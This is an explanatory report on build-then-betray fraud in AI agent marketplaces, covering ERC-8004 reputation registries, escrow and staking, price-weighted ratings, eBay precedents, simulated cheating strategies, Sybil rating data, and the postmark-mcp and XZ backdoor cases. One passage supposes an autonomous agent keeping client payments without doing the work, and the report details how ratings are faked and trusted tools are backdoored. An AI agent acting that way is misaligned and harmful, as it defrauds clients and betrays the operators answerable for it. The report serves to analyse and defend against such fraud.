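# Build-then-betray strategies in AI agent markets, and stake sizing as a defence

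## What is a build-then-betray strategy, and what does an agent's track record contain?

In a build-then-betray strategy, a seller in a reputation-based market does many cheap jobs well to collect good ratings, then uses those ratings to win an expensive job and cheats on it. In a growing number of markets, the sellers are AI agents, programs built on an AI model that take on tasks, act and receive payment with little human review. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and receives its earnings. The client, who pays for the task, may be a human or another agent.

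Suppose an agent completes 200 jobs at $5 each, and every client gives it a score of 100 out of 100. It then accepts a $20,000 job, collects the money in advance and delivers nothing. That job brings in twenty times the $1,000 it earned from the 200 honest ones.

The 200 cheap jobs are the build phase. They take real work, but each earns $5 as well as a rating, so the phase may cost the operator little or nothing. The betrayal phase is the $20,000 job, or several such jobs if the agent accepts them together before the first complaint appears. The first phase makes the second possible because few clients would send $20,000 to an unknown agent. This client pays because of the agent's track record (the history of tasks and feedback attached to one identity), which the agent built through the $5 jobs.

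Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat such a record as capital because a good record brings in future work. Whoever controls the agent can either keep drawing income from the record or make what they call a one-shot deviation, in which the agent takes a share of the money that clients currently entrust to it, loses its reputation, and starts again from a worse position. In their model, a better record attracts more business, which gives the agent both more to lose by cheating and more to take.

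Fake reviews are a different fraud, in which an operator rates its own agent through Sybil identities (many identities that one party secretly controls), so that the record describes work nobody did. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) presents a payment protocol designed to counter that attack. In the example, every client and job is real, so a filter that removed ratings without a genuine payment behind them would keep all 200. An operator can combine the two frauds by using fake reviews to skip most of the build phase where it can invent a rating for a few cents, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found on one large registry.

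In an identity reset, the operator drops the damaged identity after the betrayal and registers a new one. The operator then loses less by cheating, since the bad rating stays with the old identity, but a betrayal can be profitable without a reset. An operator who plans to leave the market with the $20,000 doesn't need a new identity. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the operator may either take a new identity after the betrayal or keep the old one with its ruined record, and recovery is costly in both cases.

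Honest failure is harder to tell apart from betrayal, because in both cases the client loses money and gets no usable work. An agent with 200 good results on $5 jobs may simply be unable to do a $20,000 one. The difference is whether someone chose the outcome, which matters because a penalty can deter betrayal, but with an incapable agent it can at most persuade the operator to turn the job down. What happens to the money afterwards is weak evidence of which occurred. An operator whose agent failed honestly can return it, but a careful cheat can deliver poor work instead of nothing and claim to have tried.

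### Who the strategist may be

An operator may intend to cheat from the first $5 job or decide to later. Gatta and colleagues let the choice recur at every moment, so an operator who began honestly can start cheating when a large enough payment arrives. The first 200 jobs look the same in both cases. On registries that allow sales, someone else may buy the identity once its record is good, and the buyer who then cheats did none of the honest jobs on that record.

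An agent may also betray without any human deciding that it should. Gatta and colleagues attribute the deviation to "the agent or the entity controlling it". An agent that pursues earnings with little supervision could end up keeping the money and skipping the work.

The remedy depends on which of these people or programs chose to cheat. Forfeiting a deposit hurts an operator who planned the theft, but it hurts the buyer of an identity only if the deposit is the buyer's own money. If the cheating came from the agent's own policy, the rule the software uses to pick its actions, the operator loses money without having intended to cheat. That loss deters the agent only to the extent that the agent's objective counts the operator's losses, though it does give the operator a reason to supervise the agent.

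### How the money moves

Whether the example works depends on how the client pays. Many agents use x402, a protocol that launched in May 2025 with Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, as its main backer. It builds payment into ordinary web requests. The client's software asks for a service, the server returns an invoice, and the software pays in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks a currency such as the dollar. This is convenient for a $5 data query, and the client risks only $5. But if the client pays at the start of a week-long job, it has no payment left to withhold. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) describes x402 payments on Base, one of the main blockchains for agent payments, as frequent and low in value, so the low-priced jobs in the example are common there.

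Escrow removes the advance payment. The client's money sits with a third party, or in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), until someone accepts the work. Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a proposal from February 2026, sets out a minimal version for agents. The client locks the funds, the provider submits work, and an evaluator, who may be the client, either triggers payment or rejects the work. If the deadline passes, the client gets a refund. Under this arrangement, the agent in the example would have to get bad work past the evaluator to cheat the client out of the $20,000.

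A stake, also called collateral or a bond, is money that an agent or its operator locks in advance and forfeits if misconduct is proven. Slashing means taking some or all of the stake. Two teams of builders describe working versions in the public discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agent registries. In AgentBond, agents lock funds in a dollar stablecoin before they accept work, and if they fail, the client receives the bond as compensation. In AgentChain, the client's payment goes into escrow and the worker locks collateral. Anyone watching then has about a day to dispute the result, and the loser of the dispute forfeits its bond. Both accounts come from the builders themselves, and AgentBond's contracts were on a test network when its team wrote.

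The size of the stake matters a lot. If the agent in the example had staked $1,000 and lost all of it to the client, the operator would still have been $19,000 ahead. Proof matters too. Another contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread objects that a bond without a mechanism for verification or disputes gives too little security for most uses, because nobody can slash a stake until somebody establishes what happened.

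### What ERC-8004 records

A client considering hiring a stranger's agent can consult a registry, a shared record of agent identities and the feedback or checks attached to them. In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard form for such registries. The registries run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where anyone can read the records and no single company can delete them. They have been live on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. Zhang and colleagues count more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

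The ERC-8004 standard has changed more than once, and descriptions of the older drafts still circulate. In the first draft, the blockchain recorded only that an agent had authorised a client to comment, and the client published the rating in a file elsewhere. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the agent to sign a permission for each client, with an expiry date. The current version replaces the score with an open-ended number and requires no permission. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, an overview from the infrastructure company Alchemy, still lists the standard as a draft in September 2026 and warns that its interfaces may change again.

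Dropping the permission both hinders and helps build-then-betray. Under the older rule, an agent about to cheat could withhold its signature to prevent the victim from leaving a bad rating. Under the present rule, the victim can always leave one, but so can anyone else, whether or not they hired the agent. The only exceptions are the agent's owner and authorised operators, whom the contract identifies by their addresses.

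ERC-8004 divides its records among three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token (an NFT) that points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where other software can reach it. A separate entry names the wallet that receives the agent's earnings, which is the owner's wallet by default. Changing it requires a signature from the new wallet. The entry is cleared when the token passes to a new owner, but the feedback stays with the token. The registry doesn't require the name of a legal person, so an identity with 200 good ratings consists of a token number and whoever currently holds the token.

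The Reputation Registry holds the feedback. Xiong and colleagues set out which parts the contract stores and which it only announces in the blockchain's event log, where outside software can read them but other contracts cannot. For one of the $5 jobs, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for one $5 job | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | the agent's token number | contract storage |
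| Client address | the wallet that sent the rating | contract storage |
| Value and decimals | 100, with 0 decimals | contract storage |
| Two tags (optional) | "starred" and a blank | contract storage |
| Revoked or not | not revoked | contract storage |
| Service address | where the client reached the agent | event log only |
| Link to a longer file, and its hash (optional) | blank | event log only |

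The value and the decimals together make one number, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. The tags name what the number measures. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the standard's examples, including "starred" for a quality rating out of 100, "uptime" for the percentage of time a service is reachable, and "responseTime" in milliseconds. These tags are suggestions, and a client may write anything in the field or leave it empty. A client can later revoke a rating. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, the documentation of a public explorer for these records, notes that the revocation is a public event, so the original stays visible.

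An entry can point to a price only in the longer file. This file may name the task or the software tool involved, and it may include a proof of payment, such as the identifier of an x402 transaction, which readers can use to look up how much was paid. But the file is optional, the registry does not check the proof, and Xiong and colleagues found one in almost no entries.

The Validation Registry is for checks on the work itself. An agent's owner or operator asks a named validator to examine a particular job, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that a specific model produced the output. The standard leaves penalties for dishonest validators to outside protocols. It also lets the agent's side decide whether to request a check. In the example, a validator would have had nothing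 to examine, because the agent had the $20,000 and had delivered no work. Xiong and colleagues saw no validation registry on the main networks up to 13 May 2026, and in September Singh reported that its designers had withdrawn it for rework. Base's documentation lists only the identity and reputation contracts.

### The average leaves out the price

Software that wants a quick answer about an agent can use the registry's summary function, getSummary. The caller supplies the agent's number, a list of clients whose ratings should count, and, if it likes, a tag. A software library for the standard, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, carries the warning that the client list must not be empty, because an average over all comers invites Sybil ratings. Back come the number of matching entries and a summary value, which Xiong and colleagues identify as the plain mean:

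average = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here n is the number of matching entries that no client has revoked, and each v is one rating with its decimals applied. The formula cannot include the price of the job because the contract does not store it.

Just before the $20,000 job, the function returns a count of 200 and an average of 100. An agent that had completed 200 jobs at $20,000 each, $4 million of work, would have the same count and average. After the job, the cheated client leaves a zero, and the average falls to 99.5. If other clients looked only at the average and required at least 90, the agent could cheat 22 more of them, for $440,000, before its average fell too low. Anyone who read the individual entries would see the zeros, so the problem is with software that pays based on the summary alone.

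The victim could try to do more damage by giving a negative rating, which the contract accepts. A single rating of −20,000 would bring the average to exactly zero. But it would also look like vandalism, and the agent would keep its feedback score of 100 on Quicknode's explorer, which excludes values outside the range from 0 to 100.

This weakness, in which a score counts a cheap transaction as much as an expensive one, is called value imbalance. The natural fix is to weight each rating by the price of the job. In the example, this lowers the score after the betrayal from 99.5 to about 4.8, because $20,000 of the agent's $21,000 in lifetime sales went wrong. That would stop a second theft but not the first, since an average of 200 perfect scores is 100 under any weighting. To be warned in time, the client needed a different figure, such as the total value of the agent's past work ($1,000)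 or its largest completed job ($5). Gatta and colleagues similarly distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind it. The closest thing ERC-8004 has to a measure of maturity is its count of entries, which is the same for 200 small jobs as for 200 large ones.

Third parties can supply some of the missing information by using "revenues", one of the suggested tags, to publish what they believe an agent has earned in total. A client who trusted the publisher could have seen that this agent's lifetime revenue was a twentieth of the price of the new job. SATI explains that the registry does not calculate this figure because contracts cannot conveniently add up all payments to an agent, and even outside software has difficulty distinguishing a payment for a service from any other transfer. But the revenue figure is a separate entry and is not used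 to weight the ratings. A caller that does not filter by tag will average the dollar amounts together with the scores.

Choosing carefully which clients' ratings to count does not help here either. The standard's main defence against fake feedback is filtering by reviewer, and Quicknode discounts ratings from wallets with little history. Both adjustments depend on who gave the rating, and the 200 clients in the example are honest people with real wallets.

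A client's exposure is the amount it could lose at a given moment, and the exposure of all clients together is the sum of what they have entrusted to the agent. During the build phase, the exposure was $5 at a time. It rose to $20,000 with job 201, and would have been $200,000 if the agent had accepted ten such jobs in the same hour. Zhang and colleagues observe that if an agent turns a registry score directly into a payment decision, it may put any amount at risk, because the reputation mechanism sets no limit.

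## What did online marketplaces learn about sellers who cheat on expensive items?

eBay, the online auction site, had a value imbalance problem more than two decades before agents had registries. The site opened in 1995 and relied on its users to police one another. Calkins (2001), in *My Reputation Always Had More Fun Than Me*, describes the method. A new user got an empty feedback file, and after each sale the buyer and the seller could each leave a positive, neutral or negative comment in the other's file. eBay collected its fees and left the two of them to arrange payment and delivery. Calkins argues that this policing became less reliable as the site grew, from about 150,000 users in 1997 to some 19 million accounts in October 2000.

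eBay also boiled the file down to a percentage of positive ratings, in which a $1 item had the same weight as a car. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *ReputationPro*, illustrate the result with an invented seller who delivers 198 phone SIM cards at $1 each and then supplies two bad iPhones at about $700 each. The seller's rating is 99%, although about 88% of the money that buyers spent went on the bad phones.

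In March 2014, a buyer on eBay's Australian forum described a case that fits this pattern (*suspected dodgy seller*, 2014). An item from China that cost about $180 had not arrived after three weeks. The seller had 100% positive feedback when the buyer ordered it, but was no longer a member when the buyer checked again. The good ratings all came from 12 sales of rings at about 20 cents each. The missing item cost about 75 times the $2.40 or so that those sales brought in. This is one buyer's account, and the seller may have been honest, since the tracking information suggested that the parcel had got lost in America.

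Other sellers skipped the cheap sales. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) describes three men who rated one another favourably several times and then sold a fake painting for a very high price.

### A five-year record

A seller with a long and, as far as anyone knew, honest record committed a much larger fraud. Wingfield reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *An eBay Merchant Disappears, Failing to Deliver the Goods* that Stewart Richardson of White Lake, Michigan, had spent five years building an eBay business in collectible figurines, some of which sold for hundreds of dollars. In the first days of January 2002, he completed his biggest series of auctions and collected hundreds of thousands of dollars. He disappeared on 17 January, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). Customers began posting warnings on 22 January, but a customer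 from a different auction praised his packaging the next day.

One of Richardson's victims, Marten Halma, had checked the ratings before he paid nearly $4,000 for six items. Victims lost between $1,000 and $20,000 each, compared with about $200 in a typical auction fraud, according to an account on the Computer Crime Research Center's website. Halma recovered much of his money through his credit card company. GigaLaw's *Man Gets Six Years for Not Delivering eBay Sales* (2006) reports that a federal judge sentenced Richardson to six years and two months in prison in June 2006.

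Richardson would probably have passed a check for earlier sales at a similar price, which the 20-cent ring seller would have failed. Halma's six items averaged about $650 each, in the range of what Richardson had been selling for years. But he had taken money for more sales at once than ever before, which raised the total his buyers stood to lose. No buyer could see that total in his feedback, and the feedback didn't reflect his disappearance until five days later.

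Richardson had a shop and a name that police could trace, and the prison sentence still came more than four years after the theft. For an agent, a registry may hold only a token number and a wallet.

### Sellers who plan their cheating

Computer scientists had proposed many formulas for judging sellers, but had mostly tested them on simulated sellers who cheated at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested five of these formulas, known as trust models, against sellers who cheated according to a plan. Their simulated market ran for 1,000 days, with 100 buyers and 1,000 products, most of them cheap. There were 250 honest sellers, 250 who cheated at random on half their sales, and 250 who followed the plan being tested. Buyers found out whether a seller had cheated them 14 days after the sale, and they always told one another the truth. Anyone could open a new account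 for free.

All sellers charged the same price for the same product. A seller kept 25% of that price as profit after delivering the product, or all of it by delivering nothing. A seller who never delivered could therefore make the same profit as an honest one with a quarter of the sales revenue.

The five models differ mainly in whose experience they use:

- **Tran and Cohen's model** has each buyer learn only from its own purchases.
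- **The Beta Reputation System** pools every buyer's reports and estimates a seller's honesty from the number of honest and dishonest sales.
- **TRAVOS** uses similar mathematics, but a buyer relies on its own experience once it has enough, and until then discounts reports from buyers who have been inaccurate.
- **Yu and Singh's model** also turns to other buyers only when a buyer's own experience is too thin, and it separates ignorance about a seller from evidence of dishonesty.
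- **Basic Trunits** has the market operator issue trust units. To make a sale, a seller must pledge a number of units that depends on the price. Its balance grows if the sale is honest, and it loses the pledged units if not.

Kerr and Cohen's value imbalance attack is a repeating form of build-then-betray. The seller cheats on large sales but makes enough honest small sales to keep a respectable rating. In their reputation lag attack, the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 days while the complaints are still on their way, and then opens a new account. In the re-entry attack, the seller never delivers anything and moves from one account to the next. The table gives the average cheater's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of each run.

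| Trust model | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Reputation lag | Re-entry | All three planned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% | 6,765% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% | 578% |

Four of the models made random cheating less profitable than honesty, but value imbalance paid better than honesty under every model except Basic Trunits. Under the Beta system, sellers using value imbalance sold about 20% less than honest sellers but earned 26% more. Given the profit margins, this implies that thefts made up only about 19% of the value of their sales. The same calculation gives between 15% and 18% for the other three models that failed to make value imbalance unprofitable relative to honesty.

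TRAVOS did much worse than the Beta system, although the two calculate trust in similar ways. Kerr and Cohen argue that a TRAVOS buyer with enough good experience of a seller ignores other buyers' reports, and so misses their warnings when the seller starts to cheat. Its safeguards against unreliable reports also slowed it down, since every report in this market was true. Agent registries face the same trade-off. A client who ignores unknown reviewers will avoid some fake praise, but may also miss a warning from the first victim of a betrayal.

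Basic Trunits held up against value imbalance because a seller gains and loses units in proportion to the value of each sale, so small sales could not earn it enough units for a very large theft. But the operator has to give new sellers some units to start with, and the re-entry attackers used those to cheat, then came back for more. Kerr and Cohen also point to "surplus trust". A seller with steady business keeps accumulating units it doesn't need, so it can lose some by cheating without hurting its business.

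Of the three attacks, the reputation lag attack most resembles an operator who builds a record, cheats and resets its identity. It failed against the Beta system and TRAVOS after the first round, apparently because buyers had already found sellers they trusted and preferred them to new accounts. The re-entry attackers got around this by advertising every product in the market, including ones they could not supply, which made it hard for buyers to find an honest seller. In the combined attack, each seller ran all three attacks through separate accounts without knowing which trust model the market used. If one failed, its account sat idle and the seller lost nothing.

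These percentages shouldn't be applied to a real market. Two thirds of the simulated sellers were dishonest, sellers could take unlimited orders, and each figure comes from a single example run, though Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs. They also guessed at the attackers' settings and didn't try to improve them, so a more careful cheat might earn more. The experiment does show that planned cheating can beat these models, and that a model's success against random cheats is poor evidence that it is safe.

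Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a seller who alternates between honesty and cheating can choose a cycle that works indefinitely against four trust models or families of models, including Yu and Singh's. They also proved that no single fixed cycle works forever against a fifth, called AER.

In the exit problem, a seller takes one large sum and leaves for good. Neither paper's attackers do this, but Kerr and Cohen list it separately and call it extremely difficult to combat. A seller who is leaving no longer needs its rating, so a lower rating afterwards does it no harm.

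### Weighting ratings by price

A price-weighted average multiplies each rating v by the price p of its job:

weighted average = (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

For the agent that took the $20,000, the average weighted by value is (1,000 × 100 + 20,000 × 0) / 21,000, or about 4.8. The next table compares the weighted and plain averages for that agent, the seller of SIM cards and phones, and a third seller. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2010) describes the third, who makes five honest sales of 700 each to a buyer and then cheats on a sixth worth 2,000. The averages use only the sales listed and count a good sale as 100 and a bad one as 0.

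| Sales | Largest before the cheating | Plain average, before and after | Weighted average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at $5, then one theft of $20,000 | $5 | 100, then 99.5 | 100, then 4.8 |
| 198 at $1, then two bad ones at $700 | $1 | 100, then 99.0 | 100, then 12.4 |
| Five at 700, then one cheat at 2,000 | 700 | 100, then 83.3 | 100, then 63.6 |

After the cheating, the weighted average is the better guide, because a third phone buyer would see 12.4 instead of 99. Before the cheating, both averages are 100 in every row.

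Weighting also limits the repeated version of the fraud but doesn't end it. If clients refuse any agent whose plain average is below 90, an agent can still cheat on one job in ten and choose the most expensive, so it could steal nearly all the money it handles. Under the weighted average, it can steal at most 10% of the value of its work. But with the 25% profit margin in Kerr and Cohen's market, an agent that stole the full 10% and lost no business over it would still earn 30% more than an honest one.

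Once an agent has made its large theft, the damage to its weighted score is nearly permanent. The agent in the example would need another $179,000 of perfect work to bring its average back to 90. Its operator would do better to register a new identity, which has no score instead of a terrible one. Punishing the old identity more heavily therefore achieves little when a new one is free.

How much weighting helps depends on the formula, too. Gaur and colleagues don't weight in direct proportion to price. In their scheme, a sale changes a seller's reputation by an amount proportional to

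η = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

where x is the price and λ is a small constant, 0.001 in their illustration. With that constant, each sale of 700 has a weight of 0.67 and the cheat at 2,000 a weight of 0.88. Their case study accordingly finds a larger drop for the cheat than an unweighted system would give. But the weight can never fall below 0.5 or rise above 1, so even the cheapest sale counts at least half as much as the most expensive. Applied to the $20,000 example, the formula would make the theft count only about twice as much as one $5 job.

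### Evidence at the price of the new job

The Beta system's standard formula estimates the chance of honesty as (h + 1) / (h + d + 2), where h is the number of honest sales and d the number of dishonest ones. If a client counts all 200 of the agent's jobs, the estimate is 201/202, or 99.5%. If the client counts only jobs of around $20,000, the estimate is 1/2, the same as for a stranger, because the agent has done none of that size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' proposal to give sellers separate scores for each price range would also show that the agent has no record with such large sums.

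Ordinary buyers have had similar advice for years. An O'Reilly guidebook to eBay suggests thinking twice before buying a Louis Vuitton bag from someone who has only traded one-cent recipes, even if all of the seller's ratings are positive.

A score can include this warning if it starts at zero and grows with the value of honest work. Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, describe one. Each good sale closes part of the gap between the seller's current score and 1, and a more expensive sale closes more of it. If all clients share one score and each buys once, honest sales with a total value of S take a new seller to

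score = 1 − 1.01^(−0.001 × S)

With $1,000 of honest work, the agent in the example would have a score of about 0.01. A single honest $20,000 job would give it a score of 0.18. In one of Gaur and Sharma's scenarios, a buyer treats sellers as reputable once they score 0.45, which takes about $60,000 of honest sales on this formula. The agent would still be on the buyer's list of newcomers, who are tried only occasionally.

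The thresholds and constants here are arbitrary, and the same rule holds back honest newcomers, who also have no large jobs behind them. But it makes the build phase expensive, because the operator would have to complete tens of thousands of dollars of real work, instead of 200 jobs at $5, before many clients offered it a large job. Gaur and Sharma expect this to deter most sellers from cheating and leaving, except when a transaction is very valuable. A seller that had earned its $60,000 record honestly could still gain by abandoning it for a large enough payment, much as Richardson did after five years.

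## Is this happening in agent markets?

Gaur and Sharma's rule would make a good record expensive to build, but on the agent registries of 2026, a good score can cost less than a cent. Researchers who studied those registries found many suspicious reviewers, but they report no agent that earned a clean record and then robbed a client. The nearest real cases are two software packages in which a maintainer published clean code first and harmful code later. In experiments, agents built on language models have planned to cheat, or cheated a little, as the end of a game approached.

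### The price of a good score

Xiong and colleagues collected every event that the ERC-8004 identity and reputation registries produced on the Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agent identities and about 155,000 ratings. Four out of five identities had no ratings.

They then calculated how many perfect ratings would lift an agent's average to a given threshold. With a threshold of 90 and a top rating of 100, an agent whose n ratings average m needs

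k = n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up

The median agent on each blockchain needs one more rating to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer. Most agents have few ratings, so each new one can move their average a lot. The average rated agent has 4.3 ratings on Base and 2.0 on Ethereum. An agent with four ratings that average 88 needs one more to reach 90, while an agent with 200 ratings that average 80 would need another 200, but few agents have close to that many.

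Anyone can rate an agent, so a rating costs only the transaction fee. The median fee is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At these fees, faking all 200 ratings of the agent in the $20,000 example would cost $0.54 on Base and $11 on Ethereum.

Faking a record saves the operator weeks of work, and the agent doesn't have to be able to do the job. It isn't necessarily cheaper than earning a record, because real jobs also bring in money. Requiring a longer record makes honest newcomers wait longer but costs a cheat only a few more cents.

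These figures apply to clients that rely on the registry's plain average instead of filtering by reviewer. The standard leaves judging the reviewers to independent services that are expected to emerge, but Xiong and colleagues found that none existed yet.

### How many of the ratings are real?

Over 98% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues looked in the optional file behind each rating for proof of payment or a link to a particular task, and counted a rating as unsupported if it had neither.

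A client might have paid without attaching the proof, so the researchers also checked the payment history of every reviewer on Base. Only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. A payment to anyone counted, so the 6.2% could include reviewers who never paid the agent they rated. The test also missed clients who paid another way, such as in a different currency or on another blockchain.

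Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. Before a new wallet can pay fees, someone has to send it a little of the blockchain's own currency. If wallet A sent the first funds to B, and B sent the first funds to C, the method puts B and C in the same group. It also connects groups across blockchains when the same address appears on more than one. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders because many unrelated users may receive money through the same contract. They flagged a majority of reviewers on all three blockchains.

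| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged through a shared first funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
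| Median cost of pushing an average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Chain, about 45 flagged wallets wrote nearly all the ratings. If a client there ignored those wallets, more than three quarters of the rated agents would have no record.

The flags identify candidate campaigns but don't prove that anyone faked a review. Two strangers' wallets can share a first funder if both people withdrew money from the same exchange, or if a platform set up the wallets for them. The paper's abstract describes "coordinated Sybil behavior", which is a stronger claim than its description of the method, where each group is called a "candidate coordinated campaign".

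The reviewers' behaviour adds to the suspicion. In the largest groups, wallets went through long lists of agents and left the same scores and tags. One wallet on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues consider this more consistent with automated seeding of reputations than with independent reviews. The pattern would also fit an automated service that checks many agents and publishes the results, which is a legitimate use of the registry. Many of the ratings on Base carry tags about risk, such as "contractrisk", which look more like the output of such a service than customer reviews.

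The effect on scores is mixed as well. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Chain and 0.2 on Base. Buying praise for one's own agents would not lower their scores, but an attack by a competitor might.

Even if half the flags were wrong, a high score on these registries would be poor evidence of past work. Build-then-betray is the slower way to get a high score, so an operator that only needs a score above 90 has little reason to use it. The strategy would become more attractive if a registry required proof of payment, because an operator can get that proof by doing cheap honest jobs. Zhang and colleagues designed their payment protocol in response to the same findings, and it limits how much trust honest agents extend to a whole network of fake identities.

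### What there is to steal

*The Web4 Agent Economy* reports that by 3 August 2026, ERC-8004 had spread to 26 active networks, with 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records. BNB Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, while Base had 11% of the identities and 79% of the feedback. The totals are approximate. The paper counts fewer identities on Base and Ethereum, and less feedback on BNB Chain, than Xiong and colleagues found in May, although registrations should only accumulate. This may be because the paper took its numbers from a public registry interface instead of reading the blockchains directly.

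Most of these identities could not betray a client because they have nothing to sell. In May, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base).

Most agents that do sell something earn very little. Xiong and colleagues added up the direct x402 payments that they could match to individual agents on Base. Among agents with at least one such payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. These figures are underestimates because they leave out payments made through escrow or to wallets shared by several agents.

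*The Web4 Agent Economy* reports a similar pattern in payment data. Over 30 days, known x402 processors handled 11.64 million payments on Base, worth about $639,000 in total. The average payment was 5.5 cents, and the average seller received less than $8 in the month. A single theft of $20,000 would have equalled about 3% of the combined revenue of all 84,314 sellers. An agent can easily build the good record described in the example in this market, but it would struggle to find a client with $20,000 to spend.

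Larger jobs may exist elsewhere, paid by invoice or through other escrow systems, and these figures wouldn't include them. The figures suggest that the profit from build-then-betray is small for now on the main public payment rail for agents. The low price of a score would matter much more if agents started taking prepaid jobs worth thousands of dollars.

Neither study reports an agent that built a record on a registry through real work and then cheated on an expensive job. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because neither study was designed to find such cases. Xiong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether manipulated scores led to financial losses.

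A betrayal would also be hard to find in the collected data. Finding one would require matching each rating to its payment, and most ratings have no payment attached. Even when a rating does have one, the money is difficult to trace to one agent. On Base, 669 ratings carried an identifier for an x402 payment, and in 668 of them the money had gone into the same escrow contract. So almost all of these ratings come from jobs where the agent did not get the money up front.

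Sales of identities may be easier to investigate. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) links each agent's ownership transfers to its feedback, so researchers could check whether an agent's ratings dropped after someone bought it.

### Betrayals through software updates

Cases in software libraries are better documented, because investigators can compare each version of a program with the one before. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a harmful package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of code that developers can install for free. The package was an MCP server (a program that lets an AI assistant use an outside service) that sent emails through Postmark, a commercial email provider.

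The first 15 versions worked as advertised, according to Koi. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address he controlled. The copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, he did not reply and deleted the package, but it kept forwarding email for people who had already installed it.

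Postmark says the developer "built trust over 15 versions", but the clean period lasted only about two days, which makes this a less convincing example of build-then-betray. Snyk, another security company, dates the first version to 15 September 2025 in *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful, but that did not happen here.

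A version number, somewhat like the registry's count of ratings, is easy to inflate. Fifteen releases look like a track record, but a developer can publish them in an afternoon. The package also benefited from trust earned elsewhere. The developer had copied Postmark's own public code and published it under the same name when Postmark had no official version on npm. Koi adds that he appeared to use his real name and had a history of legitimate projects, so some users may have trusted him because of unrelated work.

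Nobody has published a measured count of the stolen emails. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day by taking 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that a fifth of them were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails daily. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, including the clean versions. The harmful versions were on npm for no more than about eight days.

The XZ Utils case had a much longer build phase. XZ is a free compression tool included in most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor who used the name Jia Tan and sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, then other useful patches. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. They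 were probably fake identities, since their addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published an official release for the first time.

On 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan hid code in some test files, where few people would look for it. Versions of XZ that included this code let the attacker run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in. The clean period may have been shorter than that, because some changes from June 2023, which looked like ordinary improvements at the time, created an opening that the backdoor later used.

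Freund discovered the attack by chance when he noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He investigated and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after it went in. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux. The timeline lists no data or money taken by the attacker.

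Nobody could be sure at first that Jia Tan had betrayed the project. Delalande's reply on the same mailing list (2024) quotes Freund's view that the contributor was either directly involved or had a badly compromised computer. Freund thought a compromised computer less likely, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for problems the backdoor caused. A client cheated by an agent would face the same uncertainty, since someone who stole an honest operator's key could cheat clients in that operator's name.

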